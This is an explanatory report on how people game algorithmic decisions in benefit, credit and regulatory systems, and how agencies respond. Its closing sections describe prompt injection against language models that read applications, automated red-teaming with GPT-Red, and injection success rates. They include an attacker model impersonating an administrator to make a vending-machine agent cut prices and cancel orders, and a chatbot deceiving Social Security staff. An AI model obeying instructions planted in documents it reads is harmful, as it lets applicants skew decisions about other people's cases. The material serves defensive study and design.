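*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines "social burden" as what it costs qualified people to get accepted. A rule can be very accurate and still impose a large burden, as the cut-off of 70 for the repair grant does.

The burden also depends on who can manipulate cheaply, and Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019) examine groups with different costs in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*. Suppose that households in one neighborhood can inflate their scores for $100 a point, while those in another have fewer contacts and pay $200. If each neighborhood has one household at every whole-number score, the possible cut-offs have these effects:

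| Published cut-off | Neighborhood | Unqualified households accepted | Qualified households refused | Cost for all qualified households to reach the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $100 a point | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| 60 | $200 a point | 5 | 0 | $0 |
| 65 | $100 a point | 5 | 0 | $1,500 |
| 65 | $200 a point | 0 | 0 | $3,000 |
| 70 | $100 a point | 0 | 0 | $5,500 |
| 70 | $200 a point | 0 | 5 | $11,000 |

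No single cut-off is right for both neighborhoods. With a cut-off of 65, some unqualified households in the first neighborhood still get the grant. Raising it to 70 excludes five qualified households in the second, because reaching it would cost them more than $1,000. Whenever qualified households have to spend money to reach the cut-off, those in the second neighborhood must spend twice as much as those in the first with the same need.

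The agency could avoid all these mistakes with a cut-off of 70 for the first neighborhood and 65 for the second. But it would have to hold people to different standards based on where they live, which may be illegal and would be hard to defend to a household that just missed the higher cut-off. It would also have to know who can easily game the rule. In Kenya, technical skill accounted for only a small part of the differences in people's ability to do so, and the researchers couldn't observe most of the rest.

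The strategy-robust rule can reduce the burden of manipulation by putting less weight on fields that are easy to change. But its formula counts only errors in the payments, so a rule that makes everyone waste the same effort gets no penalty for it. An agency could add the burden to the total it minimizes. In the linear model, the burden is ½*β*′*C*⁻¹*β* per person, and including it would push the weights down further, reducing wasted effort at the expense of some accuracy.

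### When today's rule changes tomorrow's costs

A rule can change how much money or effort it takes to game it. Once a field affects decisions, people may find cheaper or easier ways to change it, or companies may begin selling help, as they have with training and software for Medicare's diagnosis formula. Estimates made before the rule took effect would then be out of date.

*Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models this problem over two years. In the first year, a university knows what it costs applicants to improve their test scores or their lists of extracurricular activities without becoming better qualified. The weights it gives these two measures affect the range of possible costs in the second year. The university picks the first-year weights that minimize its loss in that year plus the worst loss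 it might face in the next, assuming it will adjust the weights once it learns the new costs.

The researchers compared this rule with one that ignores the effect on future costs. They simulated applicants using published statistics on test scores and activities. The figures below are averages per 100 applicants.

| | Year 1, ignores future costs | Year 1, plans for them | Year 2, ignores future costs | Year 2, plans for them |
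|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 25.9 | 26.8 | 23.7 | 7.4 |
| Qualified applicants who manipulate | 9.1 | 23.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Unqualified applicants who manipulate | 24.6 | 13.4 | 16.5 | 2.3 |

Planning ahead made the decisions slightly worse in the first year and much better in the second. It also put a heavier burden on the first year's qualified applicants, who manipulated more than twice as often. They did not benefit from the second year's improvement, because each year has different applicants.

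The size of the improvement depends on how strongly the weights affect future costs, and the researchers chose the strength of that effect. In the simulation, putting more weight on a criterion can make it cheaper to manipulate the following year. The price evidence that Alhanouti and colleagues cite suggests the opposite, since test preparation got cheaper after universities stopped requiring tests. An agency that got the direction wrong could plan for the wrong change in costs, so it would need to track the prices of advice and other help before relying on this method.

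### Applicants and attackers

*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, distinguishes strategic applicants from the attackers in adversarial machine learning, whose aims are exactly opposed to the policymaker's. An applicant wants the payment and doesn't care whether the agency makes a mistake. If she qualifies, she and the agency both want her to get it.

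For a yes-or-no decision, adversarial training and strategic classification can lead to similar calculations. A household that will spend up to $1,000 on points at $100 each can reach the same scores as an attacker with a budget of $1,000. Kireev and colleagues use this idea when they set an attacker's budget according to what he stands to gain. The main difference is that the version of adversarial training suited to fraud detection alters only the fraudulent cases, while strategic classification also predicts what qualified people will do to get past a stricter rule.

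The difference is greater when the rule sets an amount. With a fixed budget of 0.3, as in the earlier linear example, halving a field's weight from 2 to 1 cuts the change in the score from 0.6 to 0.3. A self-interested applicant also makes a smaller change to the field when its weight is lower, so if she would change the score by 0.6 at a weight of 2, she would change it by only 0.15 at a weight of 1. An agency that expects such applicants can safely keep some weight on a useful field, where adversarial training might push the weight closer to zero.

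Adversarial training aims to protect against every change within the budget, including ones that make no sense for the person making them. A strategy-robust rule instead relies on a prediction of what people will do, and Björkegren and colleagues warn that it could perform much worse in practice if that prediction is wrong. Such a rule is therefore better suited to a large number of ordinary applicants whose behavior the agency can measure than to a few criminal groups that keep changing their methods.

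Like adversarial training, a strategy-robust rule does little against people such as the Colombian officials, who could easily change almost any answer. *C*⁻¹ is then so large that even a small weight causes a huge response. If some officials change answers and others don't, the best rule puts almost no weight on any answer and pays everyone nearly the same amount.

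## Do secrecy and frequent updates keep manipulators out?

An agency can also respond to manipulation without predicting it, by keeping its rule secret and retraining the rule whenever it stops working well. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) call this the "industry approach" in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an early draft of their Kenyan study. Similarly, the IRS revises its identity theft filters as schemes change and keeps some of the details out of public audits.

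Most of the evidence on how well secrecy and frequent updates keep manipulators out comes from theory and simulations. The main exception is a field experiment in Chilean fish markets, where human inspectors did the checking without an algorithm.

### Retraining can stop at the wrong rule

The repair grant from the last section is worth $1,000 and is meant for households with a need score of at least 60. Inflating the score costs $100 a point, and there is one household at each whole-number score. If the agency sets the cut-off at 60 without allowing for manipulation, the ten households with honest scores from 50 to 59 all inflate their scores to 60.

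At the end of the year, the agency checks who really qualified. Of the eleven households that submitted a score of exactly 60, ten were unqualified, so the agency raises the cut-off to 61. The next year, nine of the eleven households at the cut-off are unqualified, and the agency raises it again.

This continues until the cut-off reaches 65. The group at the cut-off now contains five unqualified households and six qualified ones. According to the agency's data, a higher cut-off would wrongly exclude six households to keep out five, so the agency stops there. But with the last section's cut-off of 70, the agency would make no mistakes. It can't see this because its data only show how people responded to the cut-offs it has tried.

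### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of this process. A prediction is "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A rule is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the agency no reason to change it. It is performatively optimal if no other rule would do better once people had responded to it. In the grant example, 65 is stable but only 70 is optimal.

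They proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable rule if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

- *ε* is sensitivity, which limits how far people's records move when the rule changes by one unit.
- *γ* is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the rule moves away from the best one for the current data.
- *β* is the smoothness constant, which limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a record changes. A smoother loss has a lower *β*.

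People's response to a change in the rule has to be small relative to the curvature of the loss divided by its smoothness constant. High curvature helps because a small change in the data then changes the rule only slightly.

For example, suppose tenants overstate their monthly rent by an average of $50. The agency subtracts the average overstatement from every declared rent, and tenants then exaggerate more to make up for the deduction. If the agency measures its errors with squared loss, *γ* equals *β*, so the condition is *ε* < 1, which means that tenants add less than a dollar to their overstatement for each dollar the agency deducts.

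If they add 50 cents, the average overstatement rises from $50 to $75, then to $87.50, and settles at $100. If they add $1.20, it rises from $50 to $110, then to $182, and keeps growing.

*Performative Prediction*, a later survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), states that each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most *εβ*/*γ*. Ten retrainings remove more than 99.9% of the distance if that ratio is 0.5, but may leave about a third of it if the ratio is 0.9.

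If the condition fails, retraining may never reach a stable model. Suppose a restaurant breaks the hygiene rules only when the inspectorate's model puts the chance of a violation below 50%. A prediction of 0% leads it to break the rules, so the retrained model predicts 100%. The restaurant then follows the rules, and the next model predicts 0% again.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated 18,357 loan applicants who could change three of ten fields. With their settings, the condition holds only if applicants respond very weakly, moving a field by less than about 3% of a standard deviation when the model gives it a weight of 1. However, the condition is conservative. They also tested a lender that adjusted its model slightly each time instead of refitting it completely. When sensitivity was low, that model settled, even though none of the sensitivities met the theoretical requirement for that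 method. At high sensitivities, both methods failed.

An agency can increase the curvature by penalizing large weights, although this may reduce accuracy. Later work relaxes the assumptions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) drops the curvature requirement but makes the one on sensitivity stricter. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) needs no assumption about how people respond if the agency chooses at random among all the models it has trained so far. A benefit agency might then struggle to explain to a claimant why it judged her by a three-year-old rule and her neighbor by the current one.

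A stable rule may not stay stable for long, because people get better at manipulating a rule with practice. Medicare's insurers, for example, kept finding more diagnoses after the flat cut had stopped rising. The basic theory doesn't account for this because it assumes that the same rule always produces the same behavior.

### A simulation of a thousand retrainings

Björkegren and colleagues simulated a policymaker who pays people according to three behaviors. The first is by far the best guide to what each person should receive, but it is also the easiest to manipulate. People who naturally do a lot of the first behavior can manipulate all three ten times as easily as everyone else.

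The policymaker starts with an ordinary least squares rule, observes how people respond, and fits a new one. The table shows the average squared error after people respond to each rule.

| Rule | Trained on all earlier periods | Trained on the last period only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,961 | 3,961 |
| First retraining | 626 | 626 |
| Second retraining | 8.4 | 4,332 |
| Third retraining | 4.4 | 619 |
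| 100th retraining | 2.1 | – |
| 1,000th retraining | 1.96 | 11,612 |
| 1,001st retraining | – | 565 |

The strategy-robust rule, which uses the true manipulation costs, has an error of 1.94. A policymaker who retrains on all the earlier data gets close to this only after announcing about a thousand rules. Most of the improvement comes much sooner, but the first two rules have very large errors. Paying everyone the same amount would have given an error of about 10.

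Retraining the rule on only the last period's data makes it swing back and forth. The original rule puts a weight of about 3 on the first behavior, so people manipulate that behavior heavily and it becomes unreliable. The first retraining cuts its weight to 0.06. People then have little reason to manipulate it, the new data make it look reliable again, and the second retraining raises its weight back to 3.1.

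Agencies often have good reasons to prefer recent data. After a recession, for example, old claims may no longer resemble new ones. But an agency that discards its old data may also discard the evidence that led it to stop trusting a field.

The researchers chose this example to show how badly standard methods can fail, so its errors aren't a forecast for a real program. But the policymaker in the example observes everyone's response perfectly, and nothing else changes between periods. Real agencies have noisier data and may get only one chance a year to retrain.

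A rough estimate of manipulation costs can be enough to avoid the worst rules. When the researchers used double the true costs and ignored the links between behaviors, the strategy-robust rule had an error of 10.8, which fell to 2.5 after two retrainings.

### How missed fraud corrupts the next model

The simulated policymaker always knows what each person should have received. The housing agency in the first section knows the truth only about the 240 claims it flagged, which included 40 of the 50 fraudulent ones. If 20 of those 40 claimants learn to name an older bank account, the agency will catch 20 frauds and miss 30. If it then records as legitimate every claim it paid without checking, 60% of the frauds will be mislabeled in the next training set.

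Suppose the 20 frauds the model caught all involved new accounts and the 30 it missed all involved old ones. No claim with an old account will then be labelled as fraud in the training data. The retrained model will probably treat an old account as even stronger evidence of honesty, so the trick will work better than before. The claimants will have poisoned the training data unintentionally, since they only wanted to get their own claims through.

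The agency could leave unchecked claims out of the training data, but the data would then include none of the 30 missed frauds unless random audits found some of them.

Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026) present a theoretical model of money laundering in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*. Investigators typically need weeks or months to confirm that a transfer was illegal. Meanwhile, launderers can see which transfers the authorities freeze and respond by splitting payments or replacing accounts. Freezing also removes accounts and transfers from later data, so stopping a crime early can leave less data to learn from.

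### What guarantees against poisoning cover

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate limits on the damage an attacker can do to a model that keeps learning. Their attacker sees every update to the model before choosing the next false record. They assume that each new record has the same chance of being false, and that false records can't be too extreme.

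The simplest case is a running average. Suppose the true average rent is $1,000, 5% of the records are false, and every false record is within $500 of the true average. However carefully the attacker times his records, he can shift the expected estimate by at most 5% × $500 = $25 in the long run.

For linear classifiers, Bose and colleagues calculated a similar limit on the model's long-run average loss. An agency can lower the limit by changing how fast the model learns or how heavily it penalizes large weights, though the model then performs somewhat worse on clean data. They tested the method on image recognition with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and none of their attacks pushed the average loss above the limit. They left deep neural networks to future work.

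A guarantee of this kind may do little to protect a benefit agency. The 30 mislabeled claims are only 0.3% of the agency's 10,000 claims, far below the shares in those tests, but they are most of the fraudulent ones. The average loss over all claims could stay low even if the model missed every fraudulent claim, so the agency would need a separate limit on the loss for fraudulent claims. The poisoned share is also unlikely to stay fixed, because it grows as more people learn to name an old account.

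### Why agencies hide their rules

Secrecy might slow this learning. Sinclair, a researcher at the British legal charity Public Law Project, describes three instances in which UK ministries withheld details of tools that sort or flag cases.

In 2020, the UK's borders and immigration inspector recommended that the Home Office publish as much as possible about a tool for sorting visa applications. The ministry refused, saying this would help "unscrupulous parties" manipulate the system. It also withheld some of its criteria for choosing which marriages to investigate as possible shams. The Department for Work and Pensions wouldn't reveal any of the factors in its benefit fraud algorithm to a disabled people's group whose members it had repeatedly investigated. British freedom-of-information law lets public bodies withhold material if releasing it would prejudice crime prevention or immigration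 control.

The fear of manipulation is reasonable. Colombian scores began to bunch below the cut-off soon after local officials received the formula, and in Kenya, disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%.

Sinclair objects to using the fear of manipulation as a blanket excuse for secrecy. People can't change fixed traits such as nationality, so disclosing that a visa tool uses nationality wouldn't help anyone game it, but it would let the public debate whether the tool should use it. People also have less room to manipulate facts that the agency verifies independently. She suggests that agencies could name the remaining fields without revealing their weights, as banks do with credit scores.

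Hiding the weights works better for fields that are expensive or difficult to change. A claimant choosing which of two such fields to change would want to know which one counts for more, but she can name an older bank account without knowing how many points it saves her.

### When people have to guess

People who can't see a rule may still try to learn it from their friends' results. In Germany, a public campaign collected data from volunteers to reconstruct the secret credit score of SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when people respond to their best guess of the rule. It defines the "price of opacity" as the rule's error rate when people guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it.

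Even a good guess at a secret cut-off can cause many mistakes. Suppose the agency sets the cut-off for the repair grant at 70, expecting qualified households to inflate their scores to reach it, but keeps the number secret. If everyone believes it is 68, qualified households with honest scores from 60 to 67 inflate to 68 and fail. Those at 68 and 69 also fail, because they see no need to inflate. All ten of these households lose the grant because of a two-point error. If everyone instead believes the cut-off is 72, only the households at 60 and 61 lose the grant, because they think inflating that far isn't worth it.

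Secrecy can also help. If the real cut-off is 60 but everyone believes it is 70, no unqualified household tries to reach it and the agency makes no mistakes. But this depends on a false belief that one successful applicant could correct.

Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 records from Prosper, an online lending platform, to simulate applicants inferring a secret, strategy-robust rule from a sample of other people's results. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few results, and still by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. When applicants saw few results, about half of the creditworthy applicants whom the rule would have accepted under full disclosure failed to get a loan, so secrecy hurts people with few contacts most.

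These results apply to a rule designed for people who know it. An agency that plans to keep its rule secret could design it for people who are guessing, but it would need to predict their guesses. The simulation also doesn't show that an ordinary rule would work better if the lender published it.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study secrecy and updating together in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* In their model, the decision-maker changes the rule over time, and applicants respond to a weighted average of the old rules. Each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by *γ*, a number between 0 and 1 that is unrelated to the curvature above. They prove that, in the worst case, hiding the current rule can multiply the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − *γ*), or tenfold if *γ* is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of different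 honest records that people could turn into the same false one.

This is partly because secrecy makes the agency's own data worse. Someone who knows she can't satisfy the rule has no reason to change her record, so the agency sees her honest record when it refuses her. If the rule is secret and she has to guess, she may change her record and still be refused. The agency then has to work out which of many possible honest records she started with, so it learns less from each mistake.

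These worst-case results assume that a perfect rule exists, that the agency learns the truth after every decision, and that applicants only want to be accepted. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) explains that openness can help with such applicants because their interests aren't completely opposed to the decision-maker's, and a decision-maker can steer people who know the rule. An agency has much less to gain from disclosing its filters to identity thieves.

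### The right to an explanation

European law limits how much an agency can hide. Under Articles 13 to 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a fraud score that caseworkers nearly always follow.

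The court went further in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer who couldn't get a phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. That would help an honest applicant correct a mistake, but it would also help a manipulator choose which data to change.

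Article 23 of the GDPR still allows national laws to restrict these rights where this is necessary and proportionate, for instance to detect crime or protect taxation and social security. But a fear of gaming doesn't always justify secrecy. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could properly check how the system worked. The government had withheld the risk indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behavior to them.

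One compromise is to show the full rule to a court or regulator in confidence. The 2025 ruling requires this when a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, and the court or regulator then decides how much the customer may see. This lets an outsider check the rule for errors and discrimination without teaching applicants how to get around it.

### Checks that nobody can predict

An agency can also publish its criteria and keep secret only which cases it will check. If it picks cases at random, it can even publish the rate, because knowing that it checks 2% of claims doesn't tell anyone whether theirs will be checked.

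In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) tested unpredictable checks in Chile. The country bans the sale of hake, a critically endangered fish, every September. They randomly assigned markets to receive government inspections and varied how frequent and predictable the visits were. Researchers posing as shoppers then tried to buy hake to detect illegal sales that the inspectors missed.

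Inspections reduced illegal sales but didn't end them. Visits on a predictable schedule became less effective as vendors moved their sales to other days and markets. Many vendors also sold hake from hidden stocks. Frequent inspections worked less well than infrequent ones, apparently because vendors learned more from each visit about what the inspectors overlooked.

A simplified version of the researchers' model shows how this can happen. Suppose a vendor can earn $20 a day from selling hake, expects a 30% chance of an inspection that day, and would be fined $100 if an inspector found the fish. She would lose $10 on average by selling openly, so she obeys the ban. After several visits, she learns that hiding the fish costs $5 and avoids 60% of fines. Her expected fine falls from $30 to $12, and selling now earns her $3 on average.

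In an earlier version of the study, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) reported that a campaign telling consumers about the ban achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme. The campaign was almost as cost-effective and easier to run, and the government chose to expand it.

The experiment suggests that a benefit agency should vary what caseworkers examine as well as whom they check. If caseworkers request the same three documents in every random check, people will learn to prepare those three.

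Random checks alone may also be too rare to deter fraud. If a false claim is worth $2,000 and someone who gets caught loses the money and pays an $8,000 penalty, cheating stops paying only when the agency checks at least 20% of claims. That would be 2,000 of the housing agency's 10,000 claims, compared with the 240 it flags now, and nearly all the people checked would be honest. A thief using a stolen identity may not expect to pay the penalty, so even that rate might not deter him.

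## What changes when language models write and read the submissions?

Most of the defenses so far assume that a false claim takes some effort to produce and that the algorithm reads it as a set of fields. Language models, programs that write text in response to instructions, weaken both assumptions. Applicants can use them to write false statements with little effort, and agencies can use them to read what applicants send.

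Evidence on false applications and comments comes from public bodies but rarely shows what part a language model played. Almost all the evidence on attacks against models that read submissions comes from tests on commercial systems.

### Fake comments before and after language models

US agencies generally must invite public comment on proposed regulations. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic over others. New York's attorney general later found that 18 million of them were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

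Marketing companies called lead generators produced 8.5 million of the fake comments for a campaign that the broadband industry funded, and received more than $4 million, roughly 50 cents a comment. *AG Report* (Today's General Counsel, 2021) adds that fakes came from both sides of the debate, and that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. About 7.7 million comments apparently came from one college student in California, according to *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* (The Daily Beast).

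One student could already send millions of comments in 2017, so a language model mainly adds variety. The researchers in Colombia found suspicious records by searching for nearly identical answers, and a similar search can find comments copied from a template. The search works much less well if a model has worded the same argument in thousands of different ways. An agency can still check by contacting a sample of the senders, because a model can't supply real people who will confirm that they sent the comments.

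People can inflate a comment count without submitting fake comments. Until September 2026, the form on regulations.gov, the US government's main website for comments, asked people who attached a file how many others it represented. The site added their answer, which could be as high as 999,999, to the public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a test in which they raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, when the true number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question on September 4.

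Officials in some US communities have also received large numbers of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, according to *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The apparent fakery isn't evidence that a language model wrote the comments.

Officials decide what to do with comments, so none of these cases shows anyone fooling a decision algorithm. A false count may not change the decision much either. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that US law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Agencies focus on the substance of each distinct argument. An argument submitted a million times should therefore count once, although the total may still influence journalists and politicians. Thousands of generated comments, each raising a slightly different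 technical point, could do more harm because staff would have to read them all.

### Invented students

A "ghost student" is an invented person or a stolen identity that someone enrolls at a college to collect financial aid. The U.S. Department of Education (2025) said it had stopped more than $1 billion in attempted theft of student aid since January 2025. It blamed international fraud rings and "AI bots pretending to be students", among others, and credited new controls that include identity checks for some first-time applicants. The department said that under pandemic-era rules, fewer than 1% of applicants had to verify their identity after filing the aid form.

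Known losses are much smaller. *‘Ghost Students’ Are Stealing State and Federal Aid* (2025), a Minding the Campus commentary that cites the Department, puts payments to ineligible people at nearly $90 million over three years, including $30 million to people who had died. Harris (2025), in *Department of Education stopped $1 billion in student aid fraud*, reports that more than $40 million of the $90 million went to bots posing as students. The commentary also mentions nearly 150,000 suspicious identities on current aid forms.

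These figures don't show how much language models contributed, because a "bot" can also be simple software that fills in forms. The $1 billion is also hard to interpret without knowing how the Department counted attempts. If it counted every unfinished identity check as an attempted theft, the total would include honest students who gave up.

In April 2026, the Department added automatic screening to the aid form itself. Applicants it rates high-risk must show government identification and pass a live camera check, according to Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Initiates Student Aid Fraud Detection Tool* (2026). The College Fix's *Secretary of Education Linda McMahon hailed as ‘anti-fraud warrior’* reported that by June the Department had blocked another $150 million in fraudulent loans.

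Checking identity makes sense when convincing text is cheap, but deepfakes can fool a camera, as they did at the Chinese tax office.

In July 2023, ThinkAdvisor (2023) reported that investigators for the inspector general of the US Social Security Administration (SSA) had found a case of more direct AI use, in which a chatbot deceived agency staff. The inspector general's office announced a task force on AI fraud the same month (SSA OIG, 2023). Three years later, the office's chief strategy officer was still warning that "the criminals are looking towards AI to commit fraud" (Graham, 2026). One case and a general warning show that this happens, but not how often.

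### Documents that a caseworker can't trust

Image models make it easier to produce a false lease or pay slip, so they could weaken the caseworker's review of flagged housing claims even if the risk score still works perfectly. Caseworkers might respond by demanding more documents from everyone, which would delay honest claimants without stopping someone who can generate those documents too.

It would be safer to get the information directly from whoever issued the document, such as the claimant's employer. This would also leave fewer mislabeled claims in the next model's training data.

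### Text that acts as an instruction

An appeals office could use a language model to summarize letters, and a ministry could use one to sort consultation responses by theme, but there is little public evidence about how agencies use these models. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the US government is experimenting with AI in rulemaking, and that former federal officials warn that courts could overturn the resulting actions. Rulemaking includes drafting regulations as well as reading comments, so the article doesn't establish that agencies already use models to sort the public's submissions.

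A language model reads its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an agency asks it to summarize a claimant's statement, the request and the statement are both part of that sequence. The model has learned to follow instructions, and it may follow any that appear in the statement instead of just summarizing them. A claimant can therefore add text meant for the model, not the caseworker, to try to change what the model does.

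This is called prompt injection. An attacker can do it directly, for instance through a chatbot on an agency's website, or indirectly, by putting the text in a document or web page that the model reads, such as an appeal. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the weakness to the fact that models have no built-in way to separate instructions from data or to rank conflicting instructions. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and users' data separately, but ordinary language models have no equally reliable separation.

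An embedded instruction can do much more than a false number. In the housing score, naming an older bank account removes 20 points and can't affect anything else. If a language model reads the whole file and recommends a decision, one successful instruction could make the model ignore the employer's report, which the claimant can't edit. The length of the text is also a poor guide to how much damage it can do, so there is no obvious equivalent of a manipulation budget.

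An instruction in one submission can affect other people's cases. If a model summarizes 500 consultation responses at once, an instruction in one of them might change how the model describes the other 499. A false number in one claim can affect other claims only indirectly, for example if the agency later trains a model on it.

Deleting any text that looks like an instruction would harm honest people. A consultation response may urge the ministry to reject a proposal, and an appeal may quote a letter instructing the claimant to send bank statements. The model has to report such sentences accurately without acting on them.

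### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers try to prevent prompt injection by teaching models an instruction hierarchy. The system operator's instructions rank above the user's, and both rank above text from outside, such as a web page. The first such training method, from 2024, used three levels and artificial examples in which instructions from different levels conflicted. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies* extends this to five levels and treats violations of the highest-ranked instructions as the most serious.

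*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training tasks at OpenAI that build on an earlier dataset, *IH-Challenge* (2026). In one task, the operator tells the model never to reveal a PIN, and a lower-ranked message is designed to make the model reveal it. A program can grade the answer by checking whether it contains the PIN.

An agency can use the hierarchy by placing everything an applicant writes at the lowest level. *StruQ* puts special markers around the parts of the input to show where each came from. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) cautions that a model may ignore such markers if its developers didn't train it to use them. Repeating the operator's instructions after the user's message helps only modestly and doesn't address instructions hidden in documents.

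### Adversarial training for text

The adversarial training described earlier searches for the worst change to a record within a budget. To do something similar for text, OpenAI trained a second language model, GPT-Red, to write the attacks. Training works roughly like this:

1. A program chooses a task, such as reading email, and one place where an outsider could insert text.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defending model, and revises it.
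3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't reach.
4. The program inserts the final attack, and the defending model continues its task.
5. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack succeeds. The defending model gets one if it resists the attack and completes the task.
6. The program adjusts both models, and the process starts again.

The checks in step 3 serve the same purpose as the mask in FraudBench. The model must complete the task because it could otherwise resist every attack by refusing to read anything.

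In early experiments with only one defending model, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many models. They then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had developed for public use.

Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent commercial models. Few public agencies could afford that, so most would have to rely on work a developer had already done. The developer's attacks may not resemble what people write in benefit appeals.

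### How often attacks still succeed

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition. GPT-Red's new attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time on average, and every attack that human competitors had written failed. The test left out the safeguards that OpenAI uses around its products, so attacks could succeed less often in real use.

Results were worse in harder tests, which used GPT-Red's strongest attacks and kinds of task that the researchers had left out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. Some apparent failures may reflect ambiguous tasks or grading errors. Even so, the 4% figure is probably too optimistic for an agency whose documents differ from the training tasks.

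An average also doesn't show what happens if an attacker keeps trying. The table gives results for two earlier models from the AI company Anthropic. The first row comes from tests by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The other rows come from Anthropic's system card, a document in which a developer describes its tests of a model, as reported by VentureBeat.

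| Model and setting | Success with 1 attempt | With 10 | With 100 | With 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | – |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | – | – | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, with safeguards | – | – | – | 57.1% |

If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that the model is very hard to attack successfully in some situations and fairly easy in others.

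The two settings for Opus 4.6 also show that a result for one kind of work is a poor guide to another. None of these tests measured a model that sorts applications or summarizes appeals for a public body.

Anthropic has since released stronger models. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some cases. The older rates in the table may therefore overstate the current risk, but they show why an agency should ask how many attempts a test allowed.

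An applicant who is limited to one submission a year can still make more than one attempt. If the agency uses a commercial model, she may be able to practice on the same model at home and submit only the version that works. GPT-Red used a similar method against an AI system that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it sent the real system a message that appeared to come from a trusted administrator, and managed to cut a price to 50 cents, order an expensive item and cancel another customer's order.

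Scanned documents need separate tests because images can contain instructions too. GPT-Red learned to make a realistic receipt with an instruction in it, but Wallace and colleagues note that it trained less on images than on text. A low attack success rate for typed statements may not apply to photographs of leases.

### Limiting what the model can change

An agency can reduce the damage from a successful attack by using the language model to extract information but not to make the decision. Suppose the housing agency uses a model only to find the move-in date on each lease. Software accepts the model's answer only if it is a valid date, and the ordinary points system calculates the score.

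The claimant in the first example scored 65, including 10 points for her short tenancy. If an instruction embedded in her lease makes the model record that she moved in two years ago, her score falls to 55 and she avoids a review. But she could have achieved the same result by forging the date. The instruction can't remove the 35 points for the gap in her earnings, because the model has no access to that part of the record.

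Extraction therefore turns an open-ended attack into the familiar problem of a false field. The agency can check the date against other records or give it less weight. It loses this protection if the model also writes a free-text summary that influences the caseworker, because an attack could make the summary misleading even if every extracted field is correct.

For a consultation, the model could read each response separately and assign it to themes from a fixed list, and ordinary software could count the results. An instruction in one response then couldn't change how the model reads the others. A fixed list may miss an unexpected argument, so the agency would need an "other" category and someone to read the responses placed there. The model doesn't need permission to approve payments, send messages or open other people's files.

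Staff should also compare a random sample of the model's answers with the original submissions. If 1% of the answers are wrong, checking 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance falls to about 26%, so a sample this size could easily miss an attack that only a few people use.

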